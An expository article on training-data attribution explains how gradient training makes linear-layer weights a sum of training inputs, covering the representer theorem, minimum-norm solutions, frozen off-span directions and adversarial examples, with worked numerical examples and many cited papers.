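# Learned weights as combinations of training inputs, and their use in training-data attribution

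## Linear layers, spans and the question of which training examples matter

Training-data attribution studies how individual training examples shape the behaviour of a machine-learning model. A model learns by adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. When a model produces a surprising output, someone may want to know which examples contributed to it, such as a mislabelled photograph or a copyrighted paragraph. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which pieces of the training data to credit, and how to measure the link between the two. Usually, the behaviour is the model's output on one new input, and the pieces are single training examples. Methods differ most in how they measure the link.

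After training, the weights of a linear layer, the simplest component of a neural network, are often a weighted sum of the inputs it received. When they are, the layer's output on a new input is a sum with one term per training example. One family of attribution measures treats the examples with the largest terms as responsible for the output, which is fair under some definitions of "responsible" but not others.

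### Two readings of the question

On the additive reading, attribution divides a prediction into shares. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, require the shares to sum exactly to the prediction. They call this the efficiency axiom, after a property of the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They also list five other requirements, including that a training example with no effect on the model's output for itself should get a zero share in every other output. They prove that under any score that meets those five, a training example's contribution is its coefficient, which is the same for every new input, multiplied by a similarity between the example and the new input.

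Under the counterfactual reading, a training example matters if the prediction would have been different without it. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the prediction changes when the model is retrained without that example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define it as the change in the loss, a measure of error, on the test example. They trace the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who wrote of "case deletion diagnostics" in 1982. Computing the effect for each of *n* training examples requires training *n* + 1 models, so most practical methods approximate it.

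A training example's contribution can differ from its leave-one-out effect even when both are computed exactly. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bare similarity score does have an exact counterfactual meaning. It is proportional to the change in the new output after one extra training step that raises the output on the training example, whatever that example's label. This is a different intervention from removing the example and retraining. The paper compares several interventions on a simple classifier of clothing images whose weights have a single optimum, which allowed their effects to be computed accurately. Rankings from removing an example diverged from those from giving it extra weight. Rankings based on one training step were nearly uncorrelated with those based on letting the model settle at a new optimum.

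The gap is wider for groups of examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats the counterfactual change in test loss as a natural ground truth, and describes the common shortcut of scoring each example separately and adding the scores. This shortcut ignores interactions between examples. If two examples are nearly identical, removing either one may not change the test loss while removing both changes it a lot, and adding their individual effects would miss this.

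*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes similar examples, which lie closest to the new input, from influential ones, whose absence would be likely to change the outcome. It reports user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. A list of similar examples can therefore persuade people even if no one has checked whether they influenced the outcome.

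### A linear layer and how it learns

A linear layer turns one list of numbers, the layer input *x*, into another. In the simplest case, the layer has one list of weights, *w*, and one output. That output is the inner product of *w* and *x*, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Geometrically, a list of numbers is an arrow, or vector, and the inner product of two arrows is their lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between them. It is large when the arrows are long and point the same way, zero when they meet at right angles, and negative when the angle is more than 90 degrees. A layer with several outputs has one weight vector for each, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix *W*. Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each output.

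Training requires a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from their targets. For a single example with target *y*, a common choice is the squared error, (w · x − y)². The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes many small steps in the opposite direction. For a linear layer, each step adds multiples of the inputs the layer has just received, so the finished weights can be a weighted sum of inputs.

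A deep network stacks linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer takes the raw data as input, while each later layer takes features computed by the earlier layers, and those features change as the earlier layers learn.

### Span and projection

The span of a set of vectors is every vector that can be made by scaling and adding them. For example, if two arrows lie on the floor of a room and point in different directions, their span is the whole floor, but nothing above it.

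Let the training inputs be x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1, 0), with targets 2 and 3, and let the weight vector be w = (2, 1, 5). It fits both examples, since w · x₁ = 2 and w · x₂ = 3. The span of the inputs is the plane of vectors whose third coordinate is 0, so the projection of w onto the span is (2, 1, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 5), is the off-span part. It is orthogonal to both training inputs, so it adds nothing to either training output. The weights (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, −40) therefore fit the examples just as well.

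A model like this is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than the examples can determine. By Pythagoras, the squared length of *w* is 5 for the shadow plus 25 for the upright part. The shadow alone is therefore the shortest vector that fits, called the minimum-norm solution. It is also a sum of the training inputs, (2, 1, 0) = 1·x₁ + 1·x₂.

The two coefficients come from the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of training inputs. Here its rows are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the requirement that the sum fit both targets gives two equations:

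c₁ + c₂ = 2 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 3

Both coefficients are 1. On a new input (4, 1, 0), the model outputs 9, with 4 coming from the first example and 5 from the second. The leave-one-out effects come from removing each example in turn and refitting the shortest weight vector.

| Training example | Contribution | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = (1, 0, 0), target 2 | 4 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
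| x₂ = (1, 1, 0), target 3 | 5 | 8 | −1 |

The example with the larger contribution has the smaller leave-one-out effect because the two inputs point partly in the same direction. When x₂ is removed, the coefficient on x₁ rises from 1 to 2, which makes up for most of x₂'s lost contribution. If the inputs were orthogonal, removing one would not change the other's coefficient, and each example's contribution would be the same size as its leave-one-out effect.

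Exact duplicates are the extreme case. If x₂ occurs twice in the training set, any two coefficients that sum to 1 give the same weights, so one copy can be assigned all the credit or none of it, even though deleting either copy would leave the weights unchanged. Tsai and colleagues prove more generally that if the Gram matrix maps a set of coefficients to zero, adding that set to the existing coefficients leaves the function unchanged at every input. Choosing one set of coefficients therefore requires a further rule.

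A support vector machine separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and only some training examples, the support vectors, can have nonzero coefficients. Deleting an example with a zero coefficient leaves the boundary where it was. Deleting one with a nonzero coefficient may also leave it unchanged, because the training set may contain an identical example. Textbook accounts can easily lose this distinction between having a nonzero coefficient and affecting the boundary. The tutorial *Representer Theorem for Linear Classifiers*, for example, describes the support vectors as the examples critical for classification.

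### Kernels and the representer theorem

Many learning methods replace the raw input x with a longer list of features, φ(x), and then fit a linear model to the features. A kernel is a similarity function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), and it can often be computed without writing out the features. For example, if x = (a, b), the kernel (x · x′)² corresponds to the features φ(x) = (a², √2·ab, b²). Some kernels correspond to infinitely many features. With a kernel, the entries of the Gram matrix are k(xᵢ, xⱼ) instead of xᵢ · xⱼ.

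Infinitely many features would seem to call for infinitely many weights. The representer theorem removes the difficulty. Its classical form goes back to George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba around 1970, who treated squared error, or an exact fit, together with a penalty on the squared norm, the norm being the length of the weight vector in feature space. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, widened it. Fix a kernel and *m* training examples. Score each candidate function *f* by a cost that depends on *f* only through its outputs on the training inputs, plus a penalty that strictly increases with the norm of *f*. Then every function with the lowest possible score has the form

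f(x) = c₁k(x₁, x) + c₂k(x₂, x) + … + c_m k(x_m, x)

The proof applies the picture of the floor and the shadow to feature space. Write the weights of *f* as p + v, where *p* is the projection onto the span of the training features and *v* is the off-span part. The output on a training input xⱼ is p · φ(xⱼ) + v · φ(xⱼ), and the last term is zero because *v* is perpendicular to every training feature vector. So *v* does not affect the loss. But the squared norm is ‖p‖² + ‖v‖², so dropping a nonzero *v* lowers the penalty without changing the loss. A function with a nonzero *v* therefore cannot have the lowest score. This leaves only *p*, a weighted sum of training features, and taking its inner product with φ(x) gives the formula.

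The argument assumes very little about the cost function, which need not be convex and may be infinite for any function that misses a target. Allowing infinite values means the theorem also covers the minimum-norm solution. If the penalty never decreases as the norm grows but is sometimes flat, the theorem guarantees only that at least one lowest-scoring function has the required form. Schölkopf and colleagues also treat two variations that matter for neural networks. An unpenalized bias adds its own term to the formula. If the penalty measures distance from some starting function f₀ instead of from zero, the solution contains a multiple of f₀ as well as the sum over training examples.

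*When is there a representer theorem?* (Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil, 2008) proves the converse of the theorem for exact fitting. A penalty yields a solution in the span for every data set only if it is a nondecreasing function of the norm. Under mild conditions on the error function, the same holds when the penalty is traded off against error. Penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the weights, a popular way to push many of them to zero, does not guarantee a solution in the span.

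### Deep networks and the perceptron

A deep network does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a kernel that is fixed before fitting begins, but a network learns its features during training. The function must also be linear in its weights, and a network is not linear in the weights of its early layers, because their effect passes through the nonlinear functions above them. The theorem's penalty depends on the norm of the whole function under the chosen kernel, but engineers commonly penalise the size of the weights in every layer, which is not such a norm for any kernel chosen in advance. Finally, the theorem describes only functions with the lowest possible score, and training a large network may stop well short of that.

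Tsai and colleagues work around this by choosing a kernel anyway and fitting the nearest function of the required form to the trained network. They acknowledge that the contributions add up exactly to the fitted function's output, but match the network's own output exactly only if the network already lies in the span of kernels centred on the training points.

An older route that needs no penalty is the perceptron, a classifier Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. After each mistake, it adds the input to the weights or subtracts it, depending on the correct class. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of training inputs, and each input's coefficient is the number of mistakes made on it, with a plus or minus sign. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, proved that the perceptron is a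 case of their method, which builds a classifier from "potential functions", an early form of kernel. Their proof that the method converges in a finite number of steps therefore also covered the perceptron.

In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) credit the 1964 paper with the perceptron's dual form, which replaces the weight vector with a sum over training inputs. They present their own mathematics as a simple extension of this form from a single weight vector to the weight matrices inside a deep network. The sum follows from the update rule, so it is exact for each linear layer, even when training stops far from any minimum and the layer's input features change during training.

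## Why gradient training keeps weights in the span of the inputs

Gradient descent builds the weights of each linear layer in a deep network much as the perceptron builds its own, because the gradient for a layer's weights always contains the layer's input as a factor.

### The gradient on one example

A layer with weight matrix W receives an input x on one training example and outputs a = Wx. The error signal δ is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each entry of a.

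Now change a single weight, the one in row j and column k, by a small amount ε. Output j changes by ε·x_k and the other outputs stay where they were, so the loss changes by about δ_j·x_k·ε. The derivative is therefore

∂loss/∂W_jk = δ_j x_k

These derivatives form the matrix δxᵀ, an outer product whose row j is x multiplied by δ_j. If δ = (2, −1) and x = (1, 1, 0), the rows of the gradient are (2, 2, 0), which points in the same direction as x, and (−1, −1, 0), which points in the opposite direction.

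Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive this for squared error, where δ is Wx − y. They add that nonlinear units or a different loss change only the value of δ. The label and the layers above affect the gradient through δ.

The derivation requires that the model use W only by multiplying it with layer inputs, and that training update the entries of W directly. In *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020) study a network that breaks the second condition. Each weight is a square, w_k = u_k², and training updates u_k instead. The derivative for u_k is then 2u_k·δ·x_k, so each entry of the input gets its own scaling factor and the step no longer has to point along x.

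### From one step to a whole training run

At step t, gradient descent with learning rate η_t subtracts η_t δ_t x_tᵀ from the weights. Suppose the weights before this step equal the initial weights W₀ plus a sum of outer products. The step adds one more product, so the same description holds afterwards. It holds at the start too, when the sum is empty. By induction, after T steps,

W_T = W₀ − η₁δ₁x₁ᵀ − η₂δ₂x₂ᵀ − … − η_Tδ_Tx_Tᵀ

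Row j of this matrix equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of training inputs, in which the coefficient of x_t is −η_t times entry j of δ_t. The subscript t counts training steps, so an example used in ten passes through the data contributes ten terms. Irie and colleagues write the same formula with the factor −η_t included in the error signal.

This argument relies on very few assumptions. The loss need not be convex, the learning rate can vary, and the error signals may depend in complicated ways on every other weight in the network.

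However, the formula guarantees only that the *change* in the weights, W_T − W₀, lies in the span of the inputs. Engineers usually start deep networks from random weights, which normally have a component outside the span. Gradient steps don't change that component, so the final weights lie in the span only if the initial weights did, as they do when they start at zero.

The conclusion also holds for mini-batches. The loss on a batch of B examples is the average of B losses, so its gradient is the average of B outer products. Bouros and Liavas (2026) write out this gradient for an arbitrary layer in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*. Each step then adds a weighted sum of B inputs to each row, instead of a multiple of one input.

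Momentum, a common variation in which each step adds a fraction β of the previous step, also keeps the weights in the span of the inputs. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general reason for linear models: a method that starts in the span and combines only gradients and earlier weights stays there. The paper lists momentum, Nesterov's method and conjugate gradients as examples, but not Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately.

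Momentum changes the coefficients. With β = 0.9 and a constant learning rate η, a gradient moves the weights by η times its size immediately, by 0.9η times its size at the next step, and by 0.81η at the step after that, for a total that approaches 10η. Inputs from the last few steps of training therefore have smaller coefficients, relative to their error signals, than inputs from earlier steps.

### What counts as an input

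Biases, convolutions and embedding tables fit the same formula once one identifies their inputs correctly.

A bias is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so its gradient on one example is δ. If the bias and the weights share a learning rate, the total change in an output's bias is the sum of that output's coefficients.

**Convolutions.** A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and takes its inner product with each patch it covers, so the filter's inputs are the patches, not the whole image. Saha and colleagues stack the patches as the rows of a matrix, which turns the convolution into a matrix multiplication and shows that the filter's updates lie in the span of the patches. For a 3×3 filter on a colour image, each patch is a list of 27 numbers, and a single image supplies hundreds of patches.

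A language model first replaces each token, a word or piece of a word, with a learned vector from its embedding table. The table is a linear layer whose input is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying W by this vector picks out one column, and the outer product δxᵀ is zero outside that column. If a token never occurs in training, its vector keeps its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it or the model also uses the table to score output tokens. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) likewise notes that, in a single neuron with random inputs, a weight does not change if its input has zero variance.

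In the later layers of a language model, every token position supplies its own layer input. *Backward Lens* (2024) uses this to show that the gradient matrix for a prompt of n tokens is a sum of n outer products, so it has at most n independent directions. A long document that counts as one training example can therefore contribute thousands of inputs to the formula. Giving the whole document a single coefficient requires choosing how to combine the coefficients of those inputs.

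### Linear regression from a zero start

In linear regression, the result extends to an exact formula for the trained weights. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let y be the vector of targets. Suppose the model is overparameterised and no row of X is a linear combination of the others.

If training starts from zero, every weight vector it can reach has the form w = Xᵀα, where α lists one coefficient per example. If training also continues until the model fits the data, then Xw = y. Putting the first equation into the second gives

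XXᵀα = y

The matrix XXᵀ is the Gram matrix, and it has an inverse because the rows are independent. So

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The solution that fits the data and has no component outside the span of the inputs is the minimum-norm solution. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) proves that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent both reach it when the weights start at zero.

For a worked case, take the inputs from before, x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1, 0), with targets 1 and 3. The Gram matrix again has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the equations are

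α₁ + α₂ = 1 and α₁ + 2α₂ = 3

The coefficients are α = (−1, 2), so w = −x₁ + 2x₂ = (1, 2, 0). Gradient descent reaches the same weights. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over both examples, and the learning rate is 0.5, each step adds half the difference between an example's target and its current output to that example's coefficient.

| Step | Coefficients | Weights | Outputs on x₁ and x₂ |
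|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | (2, 1.5, 0) | 2, 3.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1.25 | (1.25, 1.25, 0) | 1.25, 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.125, 1.5 | (1.375, 1.5, 0) | 1.375, 2.875 |
| Limit | −1, 2 | (1, 2, 0) | 1, 3 |

The coefficient on x₁ starts positive and ends negative, although the target for x₁ is positive. The second example, with a coefficient of 2, would by itself produce an output of 2 on x₁, which is too high, and the first example's negative coefficient lowers it. A coefficient's sign therefore depends on the other examples as well as on the example's own label.

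The third weight never changes, because the third coordinate of both inputs is zero. If training started at (0, 0, 5), it would pass through the same coefficients and finish at (1, 2, 5), which is not the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Training from zero keeps the weights in the plane of the two inputs even when it doesn't converge, as with a learning rate of 1, where the outputs swing further and further from their targets.

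Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made this derivation well known in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Researchers at the time were puzzled that networks large enough to memorise random labels still did well on new data. The paper suggested that the training method might favour simple solutions, and used linear models as a test case. Solving the kernel version of the equation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, gave a test error of 1.2%. Adding wavelet-based preprocessing reduced the error to 0.6%.

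However, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 between those two experiments, while the error halved. Zhang and colleagues concluded that minimum norm does not predict how well a model generalises. The formula identifies the solution that training reaches, but how well that solution generalises depends on the features and the task.

### The stopping condition as a second route

Another way to show that weights are a sum of inputs is to consider only where training ends. This requires weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The training objective is then the average loss over n examples plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

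The gradient of this objective with respect to W has two parts, λW from the penalty and the average outer product from the loss. At a stationary point they cancel. Writing hᵢ for the finished network's layer input on example i, and δᵢ for its error signal there,

W = −(1/λn)(δ₁h₁ᵀ + δ₂h₂ᵀ + … + δ_nh_nᵀ)

Because of the penalty, W itself lies in the span of the inputs at any stationary point, whatever the initial weights. The stationary point does not have to be a minimum.

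Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* for any layer that enters the model through matrix multiplication. They then multiply both sides by Wᵀ to get their main result, a formula for WᵀW. They tested this formula on networks with five hidden layers, trained to convergence with λ = 0.0001 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The two sides of the formula were highly correlated in every layer. This is encouraging but fairly indirect evidence about W, since a correlation ignores overall scale.

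*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) states the condition for all of a network's weights together. If gradient descent with weight decay coefficient λ converges on a sufficiently smooth objective, the final weights equal the negative gradient of the loss divided by λ.

A single hidden neuron makes the coefficients easier to read. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) gives the condition for a neuron that outputs w · x when this is positive and zero otherwise. With squared error, the coefficient of a training input in w is

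−(a/λn) × (prediction − target)

where a is the weight on the neuron's output. This applies to inputs that activate the neuron. Inputs that leave it switched off have a coefficient of zero, apart from borderline cases where w · x is exactly zero. An example that the network fits perfectly also has a coefficient of zero, in every neuron.

The three-dimensional example behaves the same way. Setting λ = 0.05 gives λn = 0.1, and the coefficients become about −0.69 and 1.76. The outputs are 1.07 and 2.82, so the errors (output minus target) are 0.07 and −0.18. Dividing each error by 0.1 and reversing its sign gives the coefficients, up to rounding. As λ shrinks, the errors shrink and the coefficients approach −1 and 2.

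### How the two routes differ

The induction uses each layer's inputs as they were during training, while the stopping condition uses the layer inputs of the finished network. These are the same vectors in the first layer but can be very different in later layers. For example, the inputs to layer ten at step 500 were computed with the weights the first nine layers had at that step, and the finished network may no longer produce similar vectors.

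The induction holds throughout training, with or without weight decay, but computing its terms requires a record of the whole run. The terms of the second formula can be computed from the finished network and its training set alone. But that formula is exact only at a stationary point, and stopping slightly short of one can cause a large error. If the gradient of the full objective is still G when training ends, the sum of inputs differs from W by G/λ. With λ = 0.0001, that difference is 10,000 times the remaining gradient.

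The first sum approaches the second if full-batch training stays at a stationary point for long enough. Weight decay multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so W₀ and the old outer products gradually fade. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a term falls to about 37% of its size after 100,000 steps. After much longer than that at a stationary point, nearly everything left in the first sum would come from the layer inputs and error signals at that point. If training ends sooner, the weights contain a mixture of old and new features.

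### When the inputs already span everything

In the three-dimensional example, knowing that the weights lie in the span of the inputs rules out every weight vector with a nonzero third coordinate. If we add another training input, such as (0, 0, 1), it no longer rules out anything, because the inputs now span the whole space. Every weight vector is then a combination of the inputs, even one chosen at random without using the data.

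In large models, the training inputs to a layer usually span its whole input space. A layer of width d needs only d linearly independent inputs for this, and a language model trains on far more than d tokens. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million activation vectors from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with a width of 4,096. They measured how much the activations vary along each of 4,096 perpendicular directions in the residual stream, the running vector that the model's layers read from and add to. Every direction had at least 1% of the variation of the strongest one, so the activations span the whole space.

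These activations were recorded from the finished model on a sample of text, not during training. But the training inputs were far more numerous, so they probably spanned at least as much. The inputs to a convolutional filter can span the whole space much sooner. For a first-layer filter with 27 numbers per patch, one ordinary photograph may be enough.

A weaker version of the claim may still hold. The component of a gradient along some direction is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by the input's component in that direction, so the gradient tends to be small where the inputs barely vary, although many steps can add up. Wang and colleagues found that the outputs of attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, are less evenly spread. Only about 75% of their directions passed the 1% mark, and their effective rank, which measures how many directions carry substantial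 variation, was around 60% of the width. Saha and colleagues use a graded span of this kind, keeping only the leading directions of each layer's inputs, enough to account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared length, such as 97% in one image experiment.

The strict claim also remains informative when there are few inputs. *DAGER* (2024) shows that when the number of tokens in a batch is smaller than the layer's width, testing whether candidate tokens lie in the span of a gradient can recover the batch's text exactly.

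The claim that weights lie in the span of the inputs can be trivial or informative, depending on how it is derived. Suppose a network trains on 100 examples for 1,000 passes, and a hidden layer of width 4,096 receives one input vector per example. Because these vectors change during training, the induction over training steps involves up to 100,000 different vectors, which may well span the whole space. At a stationary point with weight decay, the same weights are a combination of just the 100 current input vectors.

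Even when the span is the whole space, the coefficients can still carry information. With 10 million inputs and a width of 4,096, many sets of coefficients give the same weights, as happens when an example is duplicated. The errors the network made on each example during training determine which set it ends up with, and the labels affect the coefficients only through these errors. Changing the targets for x₁ and x₂ from 2 and 3 to 1 and 3 changes their coefficients from 1 and 1 to −1 and 2, but their span remains the same plane.

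## What follows for predictions on new inputs

Every new input x is the sum of a part p, which is a linear combination of training inputs, and a part q, which is orthogonal to all of them. Gradient training changes a linear layer's response only to p, so the layer's response to q comes from the initial weights alone.

The formula for the learned weights shows why. If w₀ is the initial weight vector and cᵢ is the coefficient of training input xᵢ, the output on x is

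w · x = w₀ · x + c₁(x₁ · x) + … + c_n(x_n · x)

The inner product of q with every training input is zero, so xᵢ · x equals xᵢ · p. Separating the two parts gives

w · x = [w₀ · p + c₁(x₁ · p) + … + c_n(x_n · p)] + w₀ · q

Training can change the sum in brackets by changing the coefficients. The last term, w₀ · q, has no coefficients, so training doesn't change it.

### The example with a new input

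Starting from zero, gradient descent reached the weights (1, 2, 0), which give a prediction of 3 for the new input (1, 1, 5). The first training example has a coefficient of −1 and an inner product of 1 with the new input, so it contributes −1. The second has a coefficient of 2 and an inner product of 2, so it contributes 4.

The in-span part of the new input is (1, 1, 0), which is x₂, so the model returns x₂'s target. The off-span part, (0, 0, 5), makes up 93% of the input's squared length but has no effect on the prediction. The contributions would still be −1 and 4 if the input were (1, 1, 5000). A list of the largest contributions therefore does not show when an input is unlike anything in the training set.

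Other starting points give the following results.

| Initial weights | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | From the initial weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0.5) | −1 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | −1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |

Starting training with weights (0, 0, 0.5) raises the prediction to 5.5, and the extra 2.5 does not come from any training example. Weight decay would gradually remove it. Starting with (0.5, 0, 0) does not change the prediction, because those weights lie in the span of the training inputs and training compensates by changing the coefficient of x₁.

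If the weights start at zero, the model ignores the part of a new input that lies outside the span of the training inputs. This avoids arbitrary responses to that part, but the model also misses any information in it. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) similarly divides a change to an input into a component that a regression model can capture and a perpendicular one that it can't. When the perpendicular component changed the true answer, the model's predictions did not reflect the change. Warmuth and colleagues use the same limitation to prove a lower bound on the error for unseen orthogonal examples.

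### Directions that the data barely cover

In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) call the directions outside the span of the training inputs a "frozen subspace". They study a linear model that learns from noisy examples labelled by another linear model with random weights. With half as many examples as weights, half of the directions are frozen. Each frozen direction adds to the expected test error in proportion to the variance of the labelling model's weights plus the variance of the initial weights, and further training doesn't reduce this error. Starting from small weights reduces only the contribution from the initial weights.

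Nonlinear networks behave similarly. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) finds many directions in a network's weight space along which training barely changes the initial values. These directions depend mainly on the structure of the inputs and hardly at all on the labels, and they nearly disappear when the inputs are white noise. The experiments used small models and data sets.

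In practice, a direction is often nearly, rather than completely, absent from the data. Advani and Saxe show that the speed of learning along a direction is proportional to the variance of the inputs along it. If the variance is 100 times smaller, learning takes 100 times as long, so a training run of ordinary length may barely change the initial weight along that direction.

Training for longer can make predictions on new inputs worse, because the model starts to fit noise. He, Tsai and Ward (2022) analyze this in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* for linear regression on data that lie in a plane, plus a little noise perpendicular to it. The noise is unrelated to the targets, but in a finite sample it correlates with them slightly by chance. If the noise has standard deviation σ and there are N examples, the fitted weight along the noise direction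 is on the order of 1/(σ√N). With σ = 0.01, keeping that weight near 1 takes about 10,000 examples.

He et al. also looked for such a direction in the MNIST digits. The images vary about 5 × 10¹⁶ times more along their strongest direction than along their weakest, so the weakest is effectively outside their span. The researchers altered the first-layer weights of a trained classifier with 98.14% test accuracy along that weakest direction. This did not change the classifier's output on an image of a 2 unless they also moved the image along the same direction.

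In a network with several layers, only first-layer weights are frozen, and later layers can still amplify or shrink their effect on the output. Suppose a first-layer neuron has a frozen weight of 0.5 on the third coordinate, and the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by 1. If training raises that multiplier to 3, the network's response to the third coordinate triples, even though the frozen weight hasn't changed. He et al. prove a version of this for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. Under certain conditions on the starting weights, the off-span response grows when training has to increase the in-span weights and shrinks when training has to reduce them.

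### Small changes that flip a label

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often too slight for a person to notice, that changes a network's prediction. Frozen weights are one possible explanation for why such alterations exist. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) formalize this explanation as a theorem.

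The network has d inputs and m hidden neurons. Neuron i outputs wᵢ · x when this is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). The network's output N(x) is the sum of these values, each multiplied by a fixed number uᵢ equal to 1/√m or −1/√m, and the sign of N(x) is the predicted label. The initial entries of each wᵢ are random with variance 1/d. Training changes only the weights wᵢ, by gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent. All the training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ off-span directions.

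Melamed and colleagues first show that the output is steep in those directions. At an input x₀ in the data subspace, suppose that k neurons are active. The gradient of N with respect to the input is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over these neurons. The off-span part of each wᵢ is still a list of ℓ random numbers with variance 1/d. It also has no influence on which neurons are active, since x₀ has no off-span part. Adding k such lists, each scaled by 1/√m, gives a vector with an expected squared length of kℓ/md. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the squared length is at least half of this, so the off-span gradient has length at least

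√(kℓ/2md)

The bound does not depend on the number of training examples or on how long training lasts. It is about 0.49 when the inputs have 784 entries, the data span 32 dimensions, and half the neurons are active.

A steep slope at one point does not guarantee a label flip, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. The second theorem therefore constructs an alteration that flips the label. If N(x₀) is positive, the alteration adds the off-span parts of all neurons with negative uᵢ, subtracts those of all neurons with positive uᵢ, and scales the result. Each neuron with negative uᵢ receives a larger input, mostly because the alteration contains a copy of that neuron's frozen weights. The overlap with other neurons' weights is small when ℓ is much larger than m. Neurons with positive uᵢ receive a smaller input. Both changes lower the output, which falls below zero. If N(x₀) is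 negative, the alteration has the opposite sign. Apart from this sign, its direction is the same for every input in the data subspace.

The length of the alteration is at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons that favour the other label. When k′ is a fixed fraction of m and ℓ a fixed fraction of d, this length depends only on the size of the output. Inputs whose entries are around 1 have length √d. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the output on the training points closest to the boundary grows no faster than the square of log d, because the loss almost stops pushing once every label is right by a wide enough margin. In high dimensions, the alteration is therefore tiny compared with the input.

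However, the theorem has little application to networks of ordinary size. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push the output toward the other label, the bound is about 45 times the output, while an input with 784 entries has a length of only about 28. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden neurons when inputs have 784 entries. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof.

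Their experiments are better evidence for practical networks. In one, they trained both layers of a network with 100 hidden neurons on seven points along a line in the plane, using standard initial weights. The decision boundary passed close to the points, so moving a point a short distance off the line could change its predicted label. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

The theory suggests two remedies, smaller initial weights and weight decay, and both helped in these experiments. If the initial standard deviation is 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the off-span gradient is at most 1/√d with high probability, and flipping a label would take a change to the input about as large as the input itself. Weight decay shrinks the frozen parts of the weights at every step. Starting from standard initial weights, it would take roughly 370,000 steps to reach the same 1/√d bound with 784 input dimensions,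 a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001.

The assumption that data lie exactly in a linear subspace is the hardest to meet. Melamed and colleagues support it with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. In MNIST, 86 of 784 directions hold 90% of the variance and 153 hold 95%. In CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 directions hold 90% and 216 hold 95%. But even the small variation in the remaining directions produces a gradient, so most of the weights outside the leading directions learn slowly instead of staying frozen. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) adds that nobody can calculate ℓ exactly for real data. If the data lie on a curved surface, a linear method may count directions that point off the surface as part of it. Melamed and colleagues leave the extension to curved surfaces as an open problem.

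### Tokens that training never showed

In a language model, the one-hot vector of a token that never occurs in the training text is entirely off-span. It is orthogonal to every input the embedding table received during training, so the token's input embedding gets no gradient.

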